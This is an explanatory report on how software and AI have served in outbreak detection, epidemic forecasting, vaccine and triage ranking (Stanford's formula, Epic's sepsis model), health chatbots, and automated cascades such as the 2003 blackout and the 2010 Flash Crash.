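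Staff screen out most of what the software finds. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 99,945 items that EIOS collected for South Korea's disease control agency between June and October 2023, about 650 a day. Eight trained staff picked out 2,844 that might matter and, after checking them, classified 425 as possible threats to the country.

### What the software found in December 2019

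The first known COVID-19 patient fell ill on 1 December 2019. On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent local hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and word of them soon spread online.

HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert at 11:12 that night, apparently Boston time. The one-line alert rated the urgency three out of five, according to the Pulitzer Center (2020). ProMED, a network of human experts, published a fuller report about half an hour later. PBS's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans* reports that ProMED's deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, had begun work on that report four hours before HealthMap's alert, after a contact emailed her a social media post. HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise the importance of their alert.

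*Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) gives the reverse order, dating ProMED's report to 30 December and HealthMap's first relevant article to 31 December, the day of Wuhan's first public announcement. Time zones may explain some of the disagreement, since it was past noon on 31 December in Wuhan when HealthMap sent its alert.

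EIOS detected the outbreak on 31 December through ProMED, which had posted a machine translation of a Chinese business article about one of the notices. WHO also learned of the cases that day from Taiwan's disease control agency and from its own office in China, which had read the public announcement. WHO would therefore have known that day even without EIOS.

BlueDot alerted its clients at 10 a.m. on 31 December 2019, after its software found a Mandarin article about 27 pneumonia patients, according to Medical Xpress' *How a Canadian start-up used AI to track China virus* (2020). Wuhan's public announcement that afternoon gave the same number. If BlueDot sent its alert at 10 a.m. Toronto time, the announcement was already several hours old. BlueDot was four or five days ahead of WHO, which posted about the cases on Twitter on 4 January and alerted all governments on 5 January. BlueDot's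 *Data-as-a-Service Developer Portal* advertises a lead of nine days.

BlueDot's work on air travel was probably more useful, because it produced information that health officials could not have got by reading the first news reports sooner. In early January, BlueDot's founder and a Toronto researcher used flight data to identify Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong as the places that received the most travellers from Wuhan. Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January and Japan reported one on 16 January.

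Official action took much longer than detection:

| Date | What happened | Days since WHO learned of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO learned of the cases | 0 |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerted all governments | 5 |
| 20 January | Chinese experts publicly confirmed that the virus spread between people | 20 |
| 23 January | Wuhan locked down | 23 |
| 30 January | WHO declared an international emergency | 30 |
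| 11 March | WHO called the outbreak a pandemic | 71 |

### What a week is worth

Early in an epidemic, cases tend to grow by a constant factor in each period. If they double every *d* days, then a government that acts *t* days earlier faces fewer cases by a factor of:

2^(*t*/*d*)

If cases double every three days, a government that acts a week earlier faces about a fifth as many cases when it acts, since 2^(7/3) is 5.04. If the same measures then work equally well, the wave stays smaller by roughly that factor as it declines.

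| Time gained | Fewer cases if they double every 3 days | Fewer cases if they double every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | by 0.5% | by 0.2% |
| 1 day | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 week | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| 30 days | 1,024 times | 32 times |

HealthMap's half-hour lead over ProMED would therefore have made almost no difference, even if somebody had acted on it at once. Delays in deciding mattered far more. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably already met the criteria on 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. In eight days, cases would grow about sixfold if they doubled every three days, or two and a half times if they doubled every six.

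The true doubling time is hard to know while an epidemic is growing. Reported COVID-19 cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January 2020 to 176 on 4 February, which implies a doubling time of about six days. But countries at first tested mainly people with symptoms who had recently been to Wuhan, so these figures are a poor measure of how fast the virus was spreading among everyone else.

### What false alarms cost

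Pandemics are rare, so most strange illnesses that trigger alerts will not become one. Most missile alarms are false for the same reason. Responding to every illness alert would be expensive. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that officials feared would become a pandemic. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine slightly raised the risk of a nerve disorder called Guillain-Barré syndrome.

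Other countries' reactions can cost even more. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, infected 185 people in South Korea and cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism, compared with $1 billion for the response. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many governments halted flights from southern Africa within days. A government that expects such reactions has a reason to delay reporting an outbreak until it is sure, and by then the outbreak will be larger. Border closures can also hamper the response, as they did in 2020 when they disrupted deliveries of medical supplies. By April of that year, 75 countries had also restricted exports of such goods.

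People also learn to ignore a system that often raises false alarms. PBS compares automated disease alerts to car alarms, which go off easily and are sometimes ignored. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but HealthMap rated the start of a pandemic only three out of five, so a system that passed on only alerts rated four or five would have missed it.

Officials can avoid some of these costs by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent damage *B* in a real outbreak, it is worth taking when the probability of a real outbreak is above *C* ÷ *B*. In an invented example where early action could prevent $1 billion of damage, $10 million of extra testing is worthwhile if the probability is above 1%, while a $500 million border closure is worthwhile only if it is above 50%. Officials can also stop testing or reopen a border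 if the alarm proves false.

### Forecasts before and during COVID-19

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate current flu levels from people's searches before official figures came out. In a 2014 article in *Science*, Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. According to Fortune (2020), one cause was Google's effort to help people search for health information, which led Flu Trends to predict more illness. Google closed the website in 2015.

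*A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious version of the idea, which combines searches with official data. The official data lag one to two weeks behind events in the United States, but they let the system correct itself when people start searching differently.

COVID-19 prompted researchers to build hundreds of models that predicted who had the disease or how ill a patient would become. Wynants and colleagues reviewed these models in the medical journal *BMJ* and updated the review as new studies appeared. By the 2022 update, they had assessed 606 models, or tests of models, that predicted patients' outcomes. Only 29 had a low risk of bias, while 545 had a high risk, most often because the samples were too small or researchers had not tested the models properly.

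Models that used chest X-rays and CT scans did no better. Roberts and colleagues examined 62 studies for a 2021 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and found no model fit for clinical use. Some developers had used scans of young children as their examples of patients without COVID-19, so their models may have learned to distinguish children from adults.

Forecasts of the whole epidemic had a better record, partly because researchers could compare them on equal terms. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from dozens of teams every week and combined them into an "ensemble". Cramer and colleagues reported in 2022 that the ensemble had predicted deaths with more consistent accuracy than any individual model.

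Combining forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel out. If *n* equally good models have errors with variance *σ*², and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average forecast's error is:

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*]

Averaging 20 models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 5% of a single model's, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 81%. Teams that use the same data and similar methods tend to make the same mistakes. This may be why *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that an American COVID-19 ensemble was only 1% better than the best individual model, and that flu ensembles often ranked below some of their members.

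Forecasting models' shared errors were worst during COVID-19 surges, when forecasts mattered most. A 2024 evaluation by Lopez and colleagues covered about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. The teams gave ranges meant to contain the true number 95% of the time, but they did so less than half the time as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Many models predict largely by extending recent trends, so they tend to miss the same turning points.

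Outbreak forecasts and real-time estimates can still lag when trends change. During New Zealand's 2025 winter, forecasts were slow to pick up a rise in COVID-19, and real-time estimates made near the peaks of flu and another respiratory virus, RSV, suggested that hospital admissions were still increasing, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026).

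### How newer AI forecasts perform

The most successful recent approach uses a language model to write forecasting software rather than to make the forecast itself. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, tests each version and develops the most promising ones further. The paper compares the system's forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season with the official ensemble forecast from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

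Their measure, the weighted interval score, penalises wide ranges as well as ranges that miss the outcome, so lower scores are better. For a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If a team predicts 100 to 200 admissions and there are 230, it scores 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. If it predicts 100 to 240, it scores 140. The full measure combines many such ranges. Google's system scored 26 on average, 11% better than the CDC ensemble's 29.

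*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) showed that this advantage came almost entirely from using corrected data. Hospitals often report late, so the latest figure may change a lot afterwards. The CDC's teams had worked with the provisional figures, while Google's system, which made its forecasts after the season, used the final ones. The two were equally accurate where the latest figure had changed by no more than 1%, but Google's system did 31% better where it had changed by more than a quarter.

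Google's researchers then ran a fairer test by entering a revised system in the 2025/26 real-time forecasting competitions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, where nobody could see later corrections (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*). The system came first in all three, as Bracher and Funk acknowledge. This is strong evidence that AI can now match or beat expert teams at forecasting familiar winter diseases a few weeks ahead.

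However, a model that forecasts well one season may not do so the next. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes InfluPaint, a flu model that uses the same kind of AI as image generators. InfluPaint ranked 24th of 27 on the CDC's main measure in 2023/24, but was among the top models the next year after its developers improved it.

Asking a language model to forecast hospital figures directly works less well. *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (Makkuni and Joshi, 2026) gave a model eight weeks of COVID-19 hospital figures for each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and asked for the next week's. The model did not consistently beat simple methods, one of which just repeated the latest figure. Repeating the latest figure is often accurate, but it can never warn a hospital of a surge. Forecasts were steadier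 when the language model predicted other indicators, such as ventilator use, and a conventional statistical model used those to predict admissions.

A new disease would be harder to forecast because there would be only a few weeks of data on it at the start of a pandemic. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) found that large models often did best at predicting flu-like illness, which has a long record. For flu hospital admissions, which had only three years of data, a small model did best when the models had no other data to learn from.

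*EpiGuard* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that comes closer to early warning. In its developers' test on past data, the system forecast a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before officials announced an outbreak. The test covered only one outbreak, so it doesn't show how often the system would raise false alarms.

### When people react and testing changes

An epidemic forecast can change the epidemic by changing how people behave. If a model predicts 10,000 hospital admissions and people respond by staying at home, there may be only 4,000. The forecast will look wrong, though it may have been right about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by publishing separate projections for different responses, such as one with schools open and one with them closed. They must still predict how people will behave in each case, often without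 a precedent. Isaac Bogoch, the Toronto researcher who worked with BlueDot on the flight data, told PBS in 2020 that aggressive control measures made it harder to predict what would come next.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) tests whether a language model can make those predictions. Each week, the language model estimates how much contact different age groups have, given current policy, the school calendar and recent hospital admissions. An ordinary epidemic model then uses the estimates. The researchers tested this on the autumn wave of 2020 and withheld all later observations from the language model's instructions. But a language model trained on more recent text may have learned how people behaved that autumn, so only a test on a future epidemic could rule out this advantage.

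Changes in testing can mislead a model even if behaviour stays the same, because:

reported cases = infections × share of infections that tests detect

If infections rise by 20% while a shortage of tests reduces the share detected from 40% to 30%, reported cases will fall by 10%, and a model that learns from them may forecast a decline. Hospital admissions are more reliable because very ill people usually seek care however many tests there are, but admissions rise later than infections. They also depend partly on testing, since a hospital has to identify the disease before it can count the patient.

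### Is the bottleneck detection or the decision to act?

Once news of COVID-19 was out, deciding how to respond was a bigger problem than detecting the outbreak. Governments all received WHO's alert on 5 January 2020 and its emergency declaration on 30 January, but they responded very differently. The Independent Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively fared much better. It calls February 2020 a "lost month". Many governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed cheaper than acting while the danger was uncertain. Better detection software would not have changed that calculation much, but a good forecast might have if leaders had believed it.

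WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak about 30 days after the first known patient fell ill. Scanning the news faster would have saved hours at most, because there was hardly any news of the outbreak before the notices of 30 December 2019. Routinely sequencing samples from patients with unexplained pneumonia might have saved more time.

The South Korean results may also overstate the gain from detection. In eight cases, the agency used EIOS to find an event before WHO posted about it, by 20 days on average and by 41 days for dengue fever in Chad. But Kim and colleagues measured the time until WHO published, and WHO may have known about some of these events much earlier. Part of the 20 days may have been time WHO spent verifying reports and deciding what to publish. South Korea also learned of seven other events from WHO.

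In countries with few clinics and laboratories, detection can delay the response for much longer, as with the Liberian case that took 69 days to detect. Software that reads the news cannot find an outbreak that nobody has diagnosed or reported. Kim and colleagues suggest that they found few events in parts of Africa and East Asia partly because surveillance there is limited or because EIOS handles some languages less well. Extra laboratory supplies would probably help countries with limited surveillance more than a better algorithm would.

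Faster alerts are most useful when officials have already agreed how to respond. From May 2021 to June 2022, WHO used an algorithm to give each country an initial alert level based on its COVID-19 cases and deaths. Staff then adjusted the level for factors such as pressure on hospitals and doubts about the data. Togami and colleagues report that the result sometimes led to the rapid release of money, oxygen and tests. The Independent Panel wants a similar default for new respiratory diseases, with officials assuming that a new pathogen spreads between people unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise. That rule would cause more false alarms, but in January 2020 it could have saved up to 15 days between WHO's alert to governments and China's public confirmation that the virus was spreading between people.

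## Automated decisions about patients, vaccines and supplies

When an outbreak fills hospitals, officials have to decide who gets the first vaccines, which patients doctors see first and where to send masks and oxygen. Software can shape these decisions by ranking people or predicting what each hospital will need. Even simple software can cause problems. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a scoring formula that left nearly all of its junior doctors out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations.

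### How software ranks people

Most ranking tools give each person a score, sort the scores and stop where the supply runs out. The simplest score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × factor₁) + (weight₂ × factor₂) + …

A triage tool might weigh factors such as age, temperature and blood pressure. Designers can set the weights by hand or train a model to learn them from data on past patients. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained tool for emergency departments that converts a patient's predicted risks into an urgency level from 1 to 5, though a nurse still decides.

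A score can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* describes a 2019 study in *Science* of hospital software that used patients' health spending to measure how ill they were. Black patients tended to spend less than equally ill white patients, so the software ranked them as healthier. The researchers estimated that fixing this would more than double the share of Black patients who got the care they needed.

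Software that counts missing data as zero makes people the hospital knows little about look low-risk. An emergency is also likely to cause distribution shift, meaning that patterns in older data no longer hold. In 2019 a senior doctor's job title was a good sign of in-person contact with patients, but by late 2020 some senior doctors were seeing patients only by video.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

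Stanford Medicine offered only seven of its first 5,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses to its roughly 1,300 residents, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). Residents are qualified doctors still in training, and many of them were treating COVID-19 patients. Stanford did offer doses to senior doctors and administrators who worked from home.

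The formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). People under 25 or over 65 got extra points. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) lists three job-based inputs: how common COVID-19 was in a person's role and department, the percentage of tests there that were positive, and the role's share of all tests Stanford had collected. The first two overlap so much that the formula may have counted almost the same thing twice.

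A 29-year-old resident was too old for one age bonus and too young for the other. Residents also got zero points for location because they rotate between units and had no assigned one, according to the residents' account in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). The formula apparently did not consider who was seeing infected patients that month.

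An invented example with four employees and two doses reproduces the flaw. Age, job and location are each worth up to one point.

| Employee | Age | Job | Location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor, 68, sees patients by video | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Intensive-care nurse, 40 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Administrator, 66, works from home | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Resident, 29, rotates between emergency and intensive care | 0 | 0.6 | blank, counted as 0 | 0.6 |

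The senior doctor and the nurse get the doses. If somebody filled in the resident's location as 1.0, the resident would score 1.6 and overtake the administrator, but would still get no dose because the age points would keep the senior doctor ahead.

California's public health department, CDPH (2020), had advised hospitals to consider exposure at work first and age second. In the example, that rule would give the doses to the nurse and the resident. Stanford used the state's guidelines as one input, but it added the points for each factor together, so points for age could make up for a lack of exposure.

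It was still reasonable to consider age. Experts in Ross and Brodwin (2020), *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, suggest that the formula aimed to prevent deaths more than infections. For the general public, age is a very good guide to the risk of death. In a simulation of California's rollout, ranking people by age prevented more deaths than ranking them by any other single factor, according to the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research. But hospital staff were getting the vaccine early because they were exposed to the virus at work, and an administrator working from home was not.

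One official told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, said the lists were drafts for review, but people had treated them as final. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents were due to get one of the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not realised almost none would get one of the first 5,000. The chief residents wrote that leaders had known about the error three days before vaccinations began. Sehgal declined to comment on that.

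Leonard's explanation is the most useful because it shows what a test should have checked. A ranking can look acceptable overall but fail badly at the cutoff where the supply runs out. Counting the residents above that cutoff would have exposed the problem. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have found it by trying the tool on its staff first. The formula used no machine learning, and people had written every rule in it.

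### Committees and queues

Other hospitals had people decide who would be vaccinated first. At UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco, a group that included doctors, administrators and ethicists gave everyone who worked in high-risk areas, including cleaners, the same priority. One surgeon there got an early appointment through a lottery. Government Technology reports that just over half of the first 896 employees vaccinated were nurses and residents.

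Stanford abandoned its formula after the protest. That evening it vaccinated people in the order they arrived until the doses ran out, and one resident waited in line for 90 minutes. It then asked department heads to list the staff at highest risk. Within three days of the protest, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine.

Human decisions also went wrong, on a larger scale. Parker, Persad and Peek argue in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (2022) that the committee advising the US government on vaccines broke its own ethical principles. For example, they say it treated being 75 or older as the only sign of a high risk of dying, and implicitly endorsed first-come, first-served vaccination. State and local plans then diverged from the committee's advice and from one another, so access depended heavily on where people lived, according to *Public Perspectives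 on COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization*.

A hospital can at least test a written formula on its staff records before using it, which it cannot do with a committee's judgement. Stanford lost much of that advantage by keeping the process private. One resident told The Stanford Daily that residents, senior doctors and department chairs had no part in the decisions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

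Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 pre-pandemic hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

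The model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it found, was therefore 33%. It flagged 18% of all patients, but only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients. Doctors had also spotted many of the 843 cases the model found. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so one alert in 38 was useful.

The choice of target may explain part of this. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could give a high score to patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce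 false alarms. A higher threshold would do that, but it could only increase the number of missed cases.

### More alerts from fewer patients

The pandemic then changed who was in hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

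Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the alert rate to only 14% (953 alerts among the 6,634 patients who remained). It does not explain the other 410 alerts a day. Some of those were probably right, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis in 28% of hospital stays with a positive COVID-19 test. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody can tell from their figures whether the model became less accurate or the patients became sicker.

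Either way, the nurses had more alerts to deal with. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

Alert fatigue, the doctors' term for ignoring a system that often raises false alarms, can make a more sensitive model less useful:

share of cases caught = share the model flags × share of alerts staff act on

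Suppose a model flags 60% of sepsis cases. If staff act on 90% of its alerts, they catch 54% of cases. If they get so many alerts that they act on only half, they catch 30%. A stricter model that flagged only 40% of cases would let them catch more than that, 36%, if they still acted on 90% of its alerts.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in four health systems for *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and it beat the original in all four. But at a setting that caught 60% of cases, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The score needed for that setting ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. Silencing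 repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number but wouldn't make them more accurate. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### Trials that found a benefit

An inaccurate alert can still save lives if it prompts staff to check a patient sooner. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. A reduction of that size would, for example, lower deaths from 14 in every 100 patients to about 11. This is an association, and hospitals that introduced alerts may have improved their sepsis care in other ways at the same time.

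*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reported a far larger effect from using AI in triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. The trial randomly assigned 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system or one of two standard methods. Complications occurred in 4.4% of the AI group and 10.3% of the group sorted by the Manchester Triage System, and the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI.

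That is hard to take at face value, because triage changes the order in which doctors see patients rather than the treatment. The confidence interval is also surprisingly narrow. If the odds ratio is a simple comparison of the two groups, it implies that around 6% of the Manchester patients died in the department. In the four American health systems that tested Epic's second model, between 0.4% and 1.6% of emergency and hospital visits ended in death. The Manchester patients may have been unusually ill, but another hospital should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the result.

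Few other studies are available for comparison. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, searched a decade of research for studies of how AI triage affects workload, safety or performance and found eight that qualified. Human triage has room for improvement, since a nurse has three to five minutes to combine a patient's complaints, vital signs and history, often while tired, as *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* describes.

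### When every hospital orders at once

Ordering software can cause a shortage even if its forecast is right. Suppose ten hospitals each use 1,000 masks a week and keep four weeks' supply. They all receive a forecast that use will double. Each now needs 2,000 masks for the coming week and another 4,000 to bring its reserve back up to four weeks:

order = new weekly use + weeks of reserve × (new weekly use − old weekly use)

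So each hospital orders 6,000 masks, six times its usual order, although use has only doubled. The supplier normally makes 10,000 masks a week for the group and now has orders for 60,000. If it divides its stock in proportion to orders, each hospital receives 1,000. A buyer who expects this will order 36,000, hoping to get 6,000, and the supplier can no longer judge real need from the orders. Once the reserves are full, orders collapse, perhaps just after the supplier has paid for a new production line.

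Human buyers who read the same news would behave much the same way. Software makes it easier for them all to order on the same day, and shared forecasts make their errors add up. If 100 hospitals each make an error of typical size *σ*, the error in their total order is typically 10*σ* when the errors are independent, but 100*σ* when they all make the same one. The supplier could reduce the surge in orders by rationing based on each hospital's recent mask use, which is harder to inflate than an order.

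### Chatbot advice during an outbreak

Patients also decide for themselves whether to stay at home or go to hospital. About a third of American adults use AI for health advice, according to a poll cited in HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026). Good advice could keep people with mild symptoms out of crowded emergency departments and get seriously ill people there sooner. The main studies so far have tested everyday medical questions, not questions from an outbreak.

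In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, chatbots working alone identified the right condition in 95% of written cases. Volunteers who used the same chatbots did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than a control group without them, and chose the right action, such as calling an ambulance, less than 45% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now well out of date, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. But the models' medical knowledge was already good and people struggled to get useful advice out of them, so a newer model would help only if it were better at drawing out the relevant details.

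Another team asked five chatbots 250 questions in February 2025. Experts rated about half of all the answers problematic, compared with about a quarter of the answers about vaccines. The researchers worded the questions to provoke mistakes, so these rates are probably higher than most users would encounter, according to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*.

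Forged official advice may be a greater danger. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that, in tests, 20 models accepted false medical claims 9% of the time when the wording was casual and 46% when it resembled a hospital document. Someone spreading a false treatment during an epidemic could imitate a health ministry's bulletin, much as a forger did with the false report of a radiation leak in Pakistan.

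One answer is to restrict a chatbot to official sources. In September 2026, the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot it promises will do this. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions and found that it got some right and others wrong. Official sources can also lag behind events. In mid-January 2020, a chatbot limited to them could not have confirmed that the new coronavirus was spreading between people.

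Health agencies would also have trouble finding out that a chatbot was giving bad advice. Menczer points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that when such advice harms someone, no record exists outside the company's platform and users have no channel for reporting it. Officials can see a false rumour on social media and publish a correction, but if thousands of people received the same wrong answer in private conversations, officials might learn of it only when those people arrived at hospital.

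## Automation and spreading failures in power, computing and finance

The software that ranks patients and orders masks stops working if a hospital loses its electricity or its network. Automation usually keeps both running because it can isolate a fault faster than a person could. But it can also turn a small fault into a large one within minutes, as it did in two blackouts, a stock-market crash, a mass disconnection of data centres and a cloud-computing outage. The automation in these five events was ordinary software and protective equipment, and as far as investigators have established, AI did not start any of them.

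### Five power lines

Suppose five power lines each carry 70 units and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the others have to carry its share:

load on each remaining line = total load ÷ lines remaining

The total is 350, so losing one line leaves 87.5 units on each of the other four. Losing two leaves about 117 on each of the other three, and their protective equipment disconnects them all. The starting load makes a big difference:

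| Load on each line at the start | After losing one line | After losing two lines |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 100 |
| 70 | 87.5 | 117, so all trip |
| 85 | 106, so all trip | – |

Real power does not divide equally between lines, so some overload sooner than this.

By 2003, North American operators had to run their grids so that no single failure could start a cascade. In the example, any load up to 80 per line meets that rule. After one line fails, the grid no longer meets it, because a second failure would leave three lines, which could not carry 350 units. The rules gave operators 30 minutes to prepare for the next failure, which here means cutting the load by 50 units.

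If a second line fails before they finish, probably only automatic equipment can act in time. It can disconnect customers who together use 50 units, which leaves 100 on each line and keeps 86% of the load supplied. But the overloaded lines also trip automatically, and if they trip first, everyone loses power.

### The silent alarm of 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed shortly after 14:14. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up. Nothing warned the operators that it had stopped. When its server failed at 14:41, the system automatically moved the stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem,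 but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working.

The operators took the silence to mean the grid was fine. Most of the readings on their system were still accurate, so they could have checked them by hand if they had known. A neighbouring company phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy had no record of it. After 15:42 the technicians and operators discussed a full restart but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information for a while.

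By then FirstEnergy was losing high-voltage lines that had touched overgrown trees. At 16:05:57 another important line disconnected, although it had no fault. Its protective relay looked for short circuits by dividing voltage by current:

apparent impedance = voltage ÷ current

A low ratio of voltage to current normally means a short circuit. But if an overloaded grid's voltage drops by 10% and the current on a line rises by 50%, the ratio falls by 40% without a short circuit. The relay worked as designed, and similar relays then disconnected lines across Ohio and Michigan. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had shut down and tens of millions of people had no electricity. Power took four days to return in some areas.

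Automation also limited the damage. Some areas were cut off from the unstable part of the grid when lines disconnected, and automatic load shedding helped most of New England keep its power. The Task Force's modelling suggests that load shedding in north-east Ohio, triggered automatically by low voltage, might have stopped the overloads that spread the blackout.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that sets North American grid standards, attributes the blackout to the people and organisations that should have managed the alarm software and the trees, rather than to the software or trees themselves. That is fair, since FirstEnergy had no procedure for making sure its operators knew whether their monitoring tools worked.

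### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its computer program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume each minute, whatever the price, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. If volume doubled from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, for example, the program would try to sell 9,000 a minute instead of 4,500, even if no new buyers had arrived.

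That rule went badly wrong because high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price of the futures fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 14:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, and by 15:08 they were almost back to their earlier level.

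Automatic pauses had the opposite effect in the market for individual shares because they mainly removed buyers, whereas the futures exchange had stopped buyers and sellers together. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation. Some firms then withdrew, and some that switched to manual trading could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. Sell orders kept arriving when there was hardly anyone left to buy, and some shares changed hands for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

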